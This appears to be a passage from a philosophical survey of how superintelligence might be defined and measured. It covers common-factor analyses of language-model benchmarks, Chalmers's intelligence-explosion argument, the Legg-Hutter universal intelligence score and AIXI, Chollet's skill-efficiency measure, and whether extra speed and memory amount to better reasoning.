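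Hassabis and LeCun mean different things by "general". Hassabis means what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun means what it can learn with the resources it has. A person can be general in the first sense and specialised in the second, so most of what the two say is compatible. They mainly disagree about which sense should guide research.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't involve energy, although they present it as a restatement of the theorem. It also depends on each task needing its own share of the learning. If tasks have a common structure, as Goldblum and colleagues argue, learning one can help with many others.

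Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of general intelligence, but they want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important people do and could also do useful things people can't. This is close to Bostrom's definition, but with the emphasis on learning new tasks quickly instead of on performance. So superintelligence may be possible even if LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised.

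### A common factor and a jagged profile

The choice of weights would matter much less if systems that are good at one task tended to be good at the others, because two reasonable ways of combining the scores would rank the systems in much the same order.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain it. Statisticians look for *g* by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, the standard measure of how widely scores differ. This sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The choice of tests matters little. When researchers have calculated *g* from independently designed sets of tests, the results have correlated above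 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real ability or only a convenient summary. According to one old theory, each test draws on many small skills, and scores on different tests rise together because the tests share some of those skills. A common factor would then appear in the scores even if nobody had a single general intelligence.

Language models show an even stronger pattern. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Among the 19 with complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten tests.

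Other analyses find more than a single general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one general factor plus some smaller links between particular tests. For example, among models with the same general factor score, those that do better on a test of common sense tend to do worse on one of factual accuracy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies that needed two or more factors to explain models' scores.

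These results partly answer Hanson, who expected broad improvement to require work on many separate abilities. For some years, developers raised scores in very different subjects at once, largely by building bigger models. But the correlations probably exaggerate how general the improvement was. Krakauer points out that later models tend to be better at everything, that models learn from much the same text, and that companies develop them with known tests in mind. Similarly, a school that tested all its pupils from five to fifteen would find that vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed are correlated, mainly because older children do better at all three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the comparison with human testing as a mathematical analogy, not a claim about how models think.

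To reduce the effect of time, Krakauer also looked at models from the same period. On four tests, the common factor accounts for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that newer models specialise more, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling a wide range of facts. The last group has only four models, too few to confirm this. Some of the fall may also occur because when most models get nearly full marks on a test, the small differences that remain reveal little.

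Even if a single factor accounted for all the differences in ability between machines, the machine with the most of it could still be worse than people at some tasks. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 on a law exam and 2, 4 and 6 on folding laundry. Their scores on the two tasks rise together perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the differences between them. But a person who scores 70 on the exam and 95 on laundry is better at folding than all three. Factor analysis measures whether abilities rise together, not how each one compares with a person's.

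This is why a strong common factor is compatible with a jagged profile, in which a machine is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems could take in vast amounts of text but struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably and handle objects dexterously. Two months earlier, LeCun had similarly said that robots still can't do what any cat can. Neither observation conflicts with the factor analyses, which mostly compare models on written tests and leave out tasks that need a body.

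### An explosion without "intelligence"

The philosopher David Chalmers showed in 2010 that one of the main arguments about superintelligence, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Good assumed that more intelligent machines can design machines that are more intelligent still. Chalmers replaced intelligence with two abilities that he called G and H. (His G need not be Spearman's *g*.) G is any ability that helps to create systems with more of it, where each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create such systems. H is any ability that people care about and that would also increase if G increased enough.

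G could be programming ability. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, that program may be able to write a still better one, and so on. H might be skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. If better programmers also reason better about science, or can build separate systems that do, then growth in G raises H too. The argument doesn't require a definition of intelligence or a view on how much programming counts towards it.

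After Chalmers gave a talk on the subject, a post on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) criticised him for not specifying G, the abilities it was supposed to affect, or the function connecting them. Naming programming as a candidate partly answers this criticism. As Chalmers accepts, we don't yet know whether better programming also brings better science, diplomacy or judgement, and the answer may differ for each. His version is clearer than Good's because researchers can investigate the questions it leaves open.

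In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) finds a slip of this kind in Chalmers's evidence. To support the idea that small gains in ability lead to large gains in what people design, Chalmers compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. But Turing's skill as a designer is not the same as his intelligence. Thorstad says that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing such machines.

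### What "much" can mean

Dominance shows which of two systems is better, but not by how much. Advocates of an intelligence explosion often speak of machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines can have it, but he is more doubtful that it can be multiplied in this way.

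Thorstad's example is computer hardware. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He asks what "intelligent" would have to mean for this to be true, and why 33 million times as much of it should bring the powers people expect of a superintelligence. Performance on actual tasks has improved much more slowly. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

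Even on a single task, how much better one result is than another depends on the choice of scale. If a person answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and a machine answers 99 per cent, the machine gives 1.1 times as many right answers but makes only a tenth as many mistakes, so it could correctly be called either 10 per cent better or ten times better. Growth over time raises the same problem. A series of scores that doubles at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) looks like an explosion, but their base-2 logarithms (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) rise steadily. Chalmers acknowledges this too, and replies that the measure has to fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. This requirement rules out some strange scales but doesn't supply a unit of intelligence.

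"A thousand times more intelligent than a person" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker says what to count. "Much better at proving theorems" is easier to define, because we can measure how many problems the machine solves that nobody else can, how long it takes, how often it is wrong, or how large a team of mathematicians it would take to match it. A definition of superintelligence can require a large margin on nearly every task without requiring the margins to add up to an amount of intelligence.

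## Can superintelligence be defined without humans as the yardstick?

If superintelligence is defined by comparing machines with people, the standard changes as better tools improve human performance. A scale with fixed units, like a temperature scale, would avoid this problem. It would give every machine, person and animal a number, and superintelligence could be defined as anything above a certain number.

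In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a scale of this kind. They argue that an IQ score would not work because it only shows where someone stands in a population, and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They first define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then express each part of that definition mathematically.

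### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. After each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased towards heads, a good agent will notice and switch to guessing two.

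Legg and Hutter use rewards because not every animal or machine can understand a task explained in words, which is also why dog trainers use treats. They treat an agent as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action. The rule could be a program, a person at a keyboard or an enormous table of stored answers, because what goes on inside the agent doesn't matter.

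Legg and Hutter write *V*(*π*, *μ*) for the expected total reward of an agent *π* in an environment *μ*, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. To measure general ability, they include every computable environment. This covers games of chance, because a Turing machine can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already assume this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct only because the rule behind it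 is simpler.

Legg and Hutter's measure of simplicity is the one that Goldblum and colleagues apply to data, the length in bits of the shortest program. Its name is Kolmogorov complexity, or *K*. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity *K*(*μ*) has a weight of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its rewards over all computable environments:

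Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, and agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9. A scores 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475, and B scores 0.3 + 0.1125 = 0.4125. A scores higher because it does better in the simpler environment, which has four times the weight.

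Specialized systems score poorly on this scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low score because chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and not one of the simplest. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that records which actions have brought the most reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

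### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, and gives each one a starting probability, or prior, that halves with every added bit of complexity. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well become more probable, and the probabilities of those that ruled it out drop to zero. Ray Solomonoff published this method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964.

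AIXI then plans by evaluating every possible sequence of its actions and the environment's responses. It calculates how probable the responses are and how much reward they would bring, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

A toy example with two hypotheses shows how this works. A machine has two levers, and the left one always pays one coin. The simpler hypothesis, with a complexity of 1 bit, is that the right lever pays nothing. The other, with a complexity of 3 bits, is that it pays two coins. Their weights of 1/2 and 1/8 correspond to probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If only one pull remains, the agent pulls left, because the right lever pays only 0.4 coins on average. With ten pulls left, it tries the right lever first. If that pays, the agent will collect 20 coins in all, and if not, it goes back to the left lever and collects nine. The average is 0.2 × 20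 + 0.8 × 9 = 11.2 coins, against ten for always pulling left. AIXI needs no separate instruction to be curious, because it explores whenever it expects this to increase its total reward.

AIXI is optimal only on average. As *From AGI to ASI* explains, no other agent earns a higher average reward across all computable environments when simpler ones are given more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Intelligence in this sense means making the choices most likely to succeed given the evidence,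 even if they sometimes turn out badly.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A game might take one line in a language with a built-in command for it and several pages in another. The Legg-Hutter score's equivalent of the language is its reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

Suppose a different reference machine swaps the complexities of A and B's two environments. A's score falls to 0.1125 + 0.1 = 0.2125 and B's rises to 0.075 + 0.45 = 0.525, so B is now the more intelligent agent, though neither has changed.

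Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and answered it with a theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so changing machines alters every complexity by at most the length of that program. They expected a switch between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of very intelligent agents. When the task is only prediction, the theorem means that a predictor with a poor choice of machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because new evidence keeps correcting it.

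Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no such reassurance is available for agents that act. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that favours one hypothesis, under which any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward for ever. Suppose the policy is always to pull the left lever, which brings a total reward of 0.2, and this hypothesis has 100 times as much weight as all the others together. Pulling the right lever then has an expected reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.01, even if it would bring the maximum reward of 1 under every other hypothesis, so AIXI pulls left. Because the hypothesis predicts zero reward only after a right pull, pulling left never gives AIXI any evidence against it, and AIXI keeps pulling left for as long as the rewards from doing so are reasonably good.

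An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as AIXI on some reference machine. AIXI is the best agent only by the standard of the machine used to build it, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no substantial and objective proof of its optimality remains.

Dominance doesn't help either, although it allowed some rankings that no choice of weights could reverse. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. When two agents first choose differently, some environment gives full reward forever after one choice and no reward after the other. An agent that does nothing therefore does better than AIXI in some environment.

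One possible remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines. We could require that short programs translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then we need to choose the standard. This requirement also might not exclude dogmatic machines, because by Leike and Hutter's formula, a machine with the 100-to-1 threat needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but Leike and Hutter report that this failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

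Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. One such agent's average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be disastrous. It could also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best performance still possible from inside the trap is easy to achieve.

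*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the use of Occam's razor to define intelligence, although it approves of measuring decisions across many environments. The score is still meaningful, because every agent has a definite score once someone has fixed the machine. But choosing the machine means choosing the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that no fact can settle which weights to choose.

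### Can a measure be useful if nobody can calculate it?

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite number of checks can prove that a sequence has none. To estimate a score, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) address how to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

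A simpler relative of the score already works as a test. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the subject continues sequences of letters such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". The test's measure of complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it only requires them to spot patterns, not to act and deal with the consequences.

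AIXI isn't computable either. *From AGI to ASI* describes programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. An agent could store AIXI's choices for the first million steps in a table, and if later rewards count for little, it would lose almost nothing however it acted afterwards. Such a table exists mathematically, but no general procedure can fill it in.

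### An agent that leaves itself out

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable environments. Because AIXI is not computable, none of them can contain AIXI itself or another agent like it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. If AIXI controlled a real robot, it could not consider that a blow to its processor might change how it thinks.

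Wyeth and Hutter review several repairs. They prefer adding a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. But this version assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what it implies about a machine that improves itself.

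They also study a more direct repair, in which the agent also predicts its own actions. They prove that this agent can fail to learn even an environment where its reward is the digit it chose. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the digits, and the agent may never pick such digits itself. A correction to the probabilities also removes the problem in environments without chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world and share it with other universal agents. The gap therefore looks like a fault in one model of an ideal agent, not a reason to give up measuring agents by their success.

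### Whose worlds count?

People want machines that are useful in this world, and average success over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to that. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of less than one part in 10³⁰, and a hospital would surely take far more bits. A machine could therefore run hospitals much better than any person and barely raise its score through that ability alone. Legg and Hutter can reply that a machine with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so it would be remarkable by anyone's standard. But this doesn't rule out that a machine with a modest score could be remarkable too.

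*From AGI to ASI* considers limiting the average to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI and require strong assumptions about which tasks to include. A less restrictive approach is to choose a reference machine on which such tasks have short programs, which gives them more weight without excluding other tasks. Either way, the weights depend on human interests, even though human performance is no longer the standard.

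### Chollet's alternative

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose one program wins 90 per cent of its matches at a new card game after ten million practice games, and another wins 80 per cent after fifty. If both started with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, though the first is the better player.

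The Legg-Hutter score partly accounts for this, because an agent that learns from few examples starts earning rewards sooner. The score doesn't depend on how much computing the agent needs. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

The two measures differ most in how they treat built-in knowledge. An agent that follows a stored table of AIXI's choices has nearly the highest Legg-Hutter score. Chollet would give it little credit, because a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can be very skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to do a new one. A machine that outperformed everyone at nearly everything after an immense amount of training would therefore be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but could be less intelligent than a child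 by Chollet's.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, accepts that such learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet's definition also still uses humans as the yardstick. He holds that any measure of intelligence applies to a particular range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with people, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles designed to be easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force, and the standard is an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this design makes the standard hard to meet just by collecting more training data, but warns that such tests may end up measuring a talent for one kind of puzzle.

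### Is there a most intelligent possible mind?

For any fixed reference machine, AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter scale. Other agents differ only in how close they come to that score, so superiority on this scale is always a matter of degree. The scale doesn't need human performance as a reference point. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests a choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly one half.

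The maximum, however, is a limit on an agent's success, not on how it reasons. If a machine used a logic that no person could follow, this would affect its score only through the rewards it earned. The most successful possible agent also isn't all-knowing. When guessing how many heads will come up in a toss of two fair coins, AIXI could do no better than a child who always guesses one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that self-improving machines might stop well short of the limits of intelligence, so it can be a mistake to model them as perfect reasoners.

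Hutter asked in 2012 whether an upper limit on intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. It would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because a faster machine would only play perfectly sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, examining every continuation to the end of the game, but this takes so much computation that in practice players can only get closer to it. If perfect play has a score *I* of 1, a program that rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 has hardly improved. Measured as 1/(1 − *I*), its score rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and would approach infinity as its play approached perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he points out that a tiny lead can be decisive, as when a sprinter wins by a fraction of a second, so a bounded score might still allow unbounded differences in power.

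Nobody knows where people stand on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that our score may not be very high even compared with some existing learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from our senses. Hutter also considers the opposite possibility, that people are close to the maximum. Behaviour that once seemed irrational often turns out to make sense given the person's actual goals, so we may be nearly as good at achieving our goals as any agent could be. In that case, even machines with enormous computing power would be somewhat more intelligent than we are, but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that we are near the maximum, though he says he can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us.

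A threshold on the Legg-Hutter scale could therefore define a class of very capable agents without mentioning people. To show that these agents are far more intelligent than humans, we would also have to estimate the human score.

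## Do more speed and memory amount to better reasoning?

The Legg-Hutter score ignores how much computation a machine uses, so a high score doesn't show whether the machine reasons better than people or just gets through more steps. According to one argument, these are the same thing, and a "qualitatively smarter" machine would differ from a person only in being much faster and having more memory.

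### Anyone with a pencil can run any program

A superintelligent machine would run a program, and a person with pencil and paper could carry out the same program and get the same answers. An ordinary computer does a billion simple steps in about a second, but a person doing one step a second would need nearly 32 years without sleep. If we ignore limits on time and paper, the person can work out anything the machine can, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence.

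People also make mistakes, but adding more people who are no more accurate can make the result more reliable. Suppose a clerk gets one step in twenty wrong. The chance of 100 correct steps in a row is about 0.6 per cent. If nine such clerks do each step separately and accept the majority's answer, the chance rises to 99.7 per cent, provided that their mistakes are independent.

Vinge's counterexample is a dog's mind running at very high speed. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any ..." he asks, clearly expecting the answer no. Similarly, when he discusses immortality, he thinks a person's mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up more like a repeating tape loop than a person.

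A defender of the argument can reply that people can follow written instructions and dogs can't. Running a dog's mind faster only produces more of what dogs already do, whereas a person can carry out a program that works quite differently from a human mind. (The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people can understand anything that can be explained.)

But the person who carries out the steps doesn't have to understand them. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess works through a chess program by hand, and the resulting moves beat the world champion. This person wouldn't know which piece was in danger, or even that they were playing a game. They did the work of a computer's processor, while the skill was in the instructions, without which they would play like a beginner.

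The argument also leads to an implausible conclusion. If someone wrote a program with all of a great mathematician's abilities, a careful ten-year-old could carry out its steps. By the same reasoning, the child and the mathematician would differ only in speed. Anyone who believes that the mathematician reasons better has to compare what the two can do without the program.

Someone also has to find the program. With unlimited time, a person could run every possible program, a few steps of each in turn, and check the results. This would work for proofs, because a correct proof is easy to recognise. It wouldn't show which of two medicines will help a patient, because some programs would name one medicine and some the other. Even for proofs, the search is hopeless in practice, because a program of a thousand bits is very short, yet there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of that length.

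### Why a machine a million times faster gains only four cities

The pencil-and-paper argument leaves out time, but the time a method takes often determines whether it is good or bad. Suppose a salesman has to visit 20 cities and return home by the shortest route. The simplest method is to measure every possible round trip. He has 19 choices for the first stop, 18 for the second and so on. Each trip has the same length in both directions, so he has to measure only half of them, which is 19 × 18 × … × 1 ÷ 2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips. A computer that checks a billion trips a second would take nearly two years.

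Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much better method in 1962. It builds long routes out of short ones and discards any that can't be part of the best trip. Suppose the salesman starts in Madrid, and the program compares two ways of reaching Vienna, one through Paris and then Rome, the other through Rome and then Paris. Both routes leave the same cities to visit, so the program keeps the shorter one and discards the other. For any ten cities visited after Madrid, it keeps only one of the 362,880 orders that end in the same city. For *n* cities the method takes at most about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, which is about 4 × 10⁸ when *n* is 20.

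The table shows how long each method takes at a billion steps a second, counting each complete round trip as one step.

| Cities | Trying every trip | Held-Karp method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Nearly 2 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 22 | About 800 years | 2 seconds |
| 24 | About 410,000 years | 10 seconds |

The 2ⁿ in the formula grows exponentially, meaning that each step multiplies it by the same number. Each extra city slightly more than doubles the work of the Held-Karp method. The number of round trips grows even faster, because the 21st city multiplies it by 20, the 22nd by 21, and so on.

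This is why faster hardware helps so little. A machine that tries every trip and runs a million times faster can handle 24 cities in the same two years, instead of 20. The four extra cities multiply the work by 20 × 21 × 22 × 23, or about 210,000, and a fifth city would multiply it by another 24.

A better method can outweigh an enormous difference in speed. A clerk using the Held-Karp method at one step a second would need about 64 years to find the shortest round trip through 22 cities, while a computer a billion times faster would need about 800 years if it tried every trip.

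A faster machine therefore divides the time for every task by the same number, whereas a better method's advantage can grow with the size of the task. To match the Held-Karp method, a machine that tries every trip would have to be about 150 million times faster for 20 cities and about 5 × 10¹⁸ times faster for 30. Someone who saw only the answers and finishing times for a single task couldn't tell a faster machine from one with a better method, but could find out by giving both machines larger and larger tasks.

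The Held-Karp method also eventually becomes too slow. If a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method that works for every possible table of distances can avoid exponential growth in running time. But programs that exploit the features of a particular map have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a pessimistic argument about self-improving machines. According to this argument, most interesting problems have exponentially many possible solutions, so each equal gain in performance requires several times as much computing as the last. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one copy would.

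Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against this. If each gain had required ten times the resources of the one before, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the more ape-like *Australopithecus*, but it didn't. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is extremely oversimplified, and it doesn't separate bigger brains from better-organised ones. Still, it is some evidence that minds can improve in ways that don't resemble adding computers to an exhaustive search.

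### Is the "super" only in the equipment?

Bernard Jennings accepts that machines may greatly outperform people but thinks that "superintelligence" is the wrong word for them. He prefers "super-equipped intelligence", meaning the same kind of thinking with better resources and faster execution, because he argues that researchers who explain why machines will surpass us mostly point to fast chips, large memories and the ease of sharing knowledge between copies.

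He supports this with a theory of intelligence as the ability to resolve incoherence under constraint, for example when information is incomplete or demands conflict. He names three kinds of constraint, on resources, information and structure, and four ways of dealing with them, which he calls reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation. From these he derives eight modes of reasoning, which he considers complete. In his view, a mind that used all eight perfectly could not reason any better. More computing power would let it reach more results, but not discover a ninth mode.

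Jennings considers the objection that a large enough difference in speed might become a difference in kind, as when heat turns water into steam. He replies that steam obeys the same laws of physics as water.

His ceiling depends on the theory being right, as he acknowledges, and above all on the list being complete. He says he can't conceive of a ninth mode and puts the burden of proof on those who believe in superior minds. But a person's failure to imagine something is weak evidence about whether other minds could think in ways that people can't. To prove the list complete, he would have to define the modes precisely enough to say what would fall outside them. He would also have to explain why there are eight, since three kinds of constraint and four ways of dealing with them give twelve combinations. If the modes are so broad that any new idea counts as "reinterpretation", the list is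 complete by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how good a mind can be.

Even a complete list of modes wouldn't show that machines can be superior only in their equipment, because it wouldn't limit how good the methods built from those modes can be. Both route-finding methods can be built from a Turing machine's few basic operations, yet for 20 cities one takes two years and the other less than a second. Jennings would also have to show that people are close to his ceiling.

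A machine could be qualitatively smarter than us even if Jennings is right that it couldn't have the kind of extra faculty Bostrom imagines. If its methods in most fields were as superior to ours as the Held-Karp method is to trying every trip, it would reason much better than we do in any ordinary sense.

### What a larger memory can change

Research on human experts suggests what better methods look like outside mathematics. Kaj Sotala reviews this research in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. When he has to lift someone from an awkward place, he imagines attaching the harness at different points and works out which would injure the person. Novices tend to deliberate more than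 experts and still do worse, because they don't know which facts matter. More time to think may therefore help them little.

People's mental simulations are also small. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, they usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism by imagining how inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate would develop. Less skilled experts thought only of inflation and unemployment and didn't simulate anything. But the professor expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, probably because he overestimated how ruthlessly the government would close unproductive factories. He could have added the government's caution to his next simulation as a fourth cause.

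Klein suspects that this limit comes from working memory, which holds the few things a person can keep in mind at once. Its size affects which ideas someone can combine. Three factors can interact in only four groups (three pairs and one trio), but ten can interact in 1,013. Someone who lists ten factors on paper still has to think about several of them together to notice how they affect one another. A machine that could consider thousands at once might discover connections that no person would.

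In that case, more memory would lead to better concepts, so we can't always separate the first two grades of superiority in practice. The Held-Karp method also depends on memory, since it has to store up to about 20 million partial results for 20 cities.

But adding storage may not be enough. Sotala points out that a simulated brain wouldn't gain working memory just because its computer had more RAM. Differences in working memory may depend partly on how well a brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. Learning can also help people use the same memory better. For example, children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, perhaps because they read music automatically and can give their full attention to the new instrument.

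Yudkowsky argues, as Sotala also reports, that if brain size were all that mattered, the evolution of human minds from chimpanzee-like ones would probably have taken much less time. Our brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution can change the size of an organ quickly.

Differences between people also suggest that method matters. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than the others, because some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions. They were good at breaking a question into parts and revising their estimates. This evidence covers only humans, so we can't tell from it how much a machine could improve on their methods.

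### Choosing which possibilities to consider

A computer can compare only the possibilities that its program takes into account. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that intelligence is largely a matter of choosing these possibilities well. They don't count computing power as intelligence, since nobody thinks an abacus is more intelligent than the person using it.

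Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, starts from a list of ways the world might be and works out how good each action would be in each case. It doesn't specify how to make the list. Someone who leaves out real possibilities will be too confident and may reject the best action, but including every conceivable possibility throws away useful knowledge.

Suppose a town asks its residents whether they want a new bridge. Only 60 per cent reply, and 70 per cent of those say yes. If all the people who didn't reply are against the bridge, support is 42 per cent, and if they all want it, support is 82 per cent. Asking ten times as many people won't narrow this range if the same proportion reply, and neither will a faster computer. The town needs a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with people who ignored the survey, or a believable assumption about them. If it assumes they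 share the respondents' views, it gets a single figure of 70 per cent, which may be wrong.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI of the current kind will find better assumptions than people do, because published machine-learning methods mostly fill gaps by assuming that the missing data resemble the rest. This is a reason to distrust the methods, but it's weaker evidence about what an AI system could do if asked to question that assumption. They also don't rule out a machine that handles uncertainty better than we do, in a way nobody can yet imagine. They point out that people in the nineteenth century couldn't have understood relativity or quantum mechanics.

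### The best program for a given machine

If two machines have the same hardware, information and time, any difference in what they can do must come from their programs. In an interview transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that some program must then be the smartest. A budget of 10⁴⁰ operations, for example, allows only finitely many programs, so at least one is best by whatever standard we choose. Within this budget, a program that finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities by trying every route can handle 36 cities, while one that uses the Held-Karp method can handle 119, if it has enough memory.

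It's unclear from Christiano's remark how close the human brain is to the best program for its hardware. Sotala sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near any general limit. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, brains use a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and a larger brain needs more of its volume for wiring. These mostly limit the brain's resources, so they are better evidence that machines could have more resources than that machines could have better methods.

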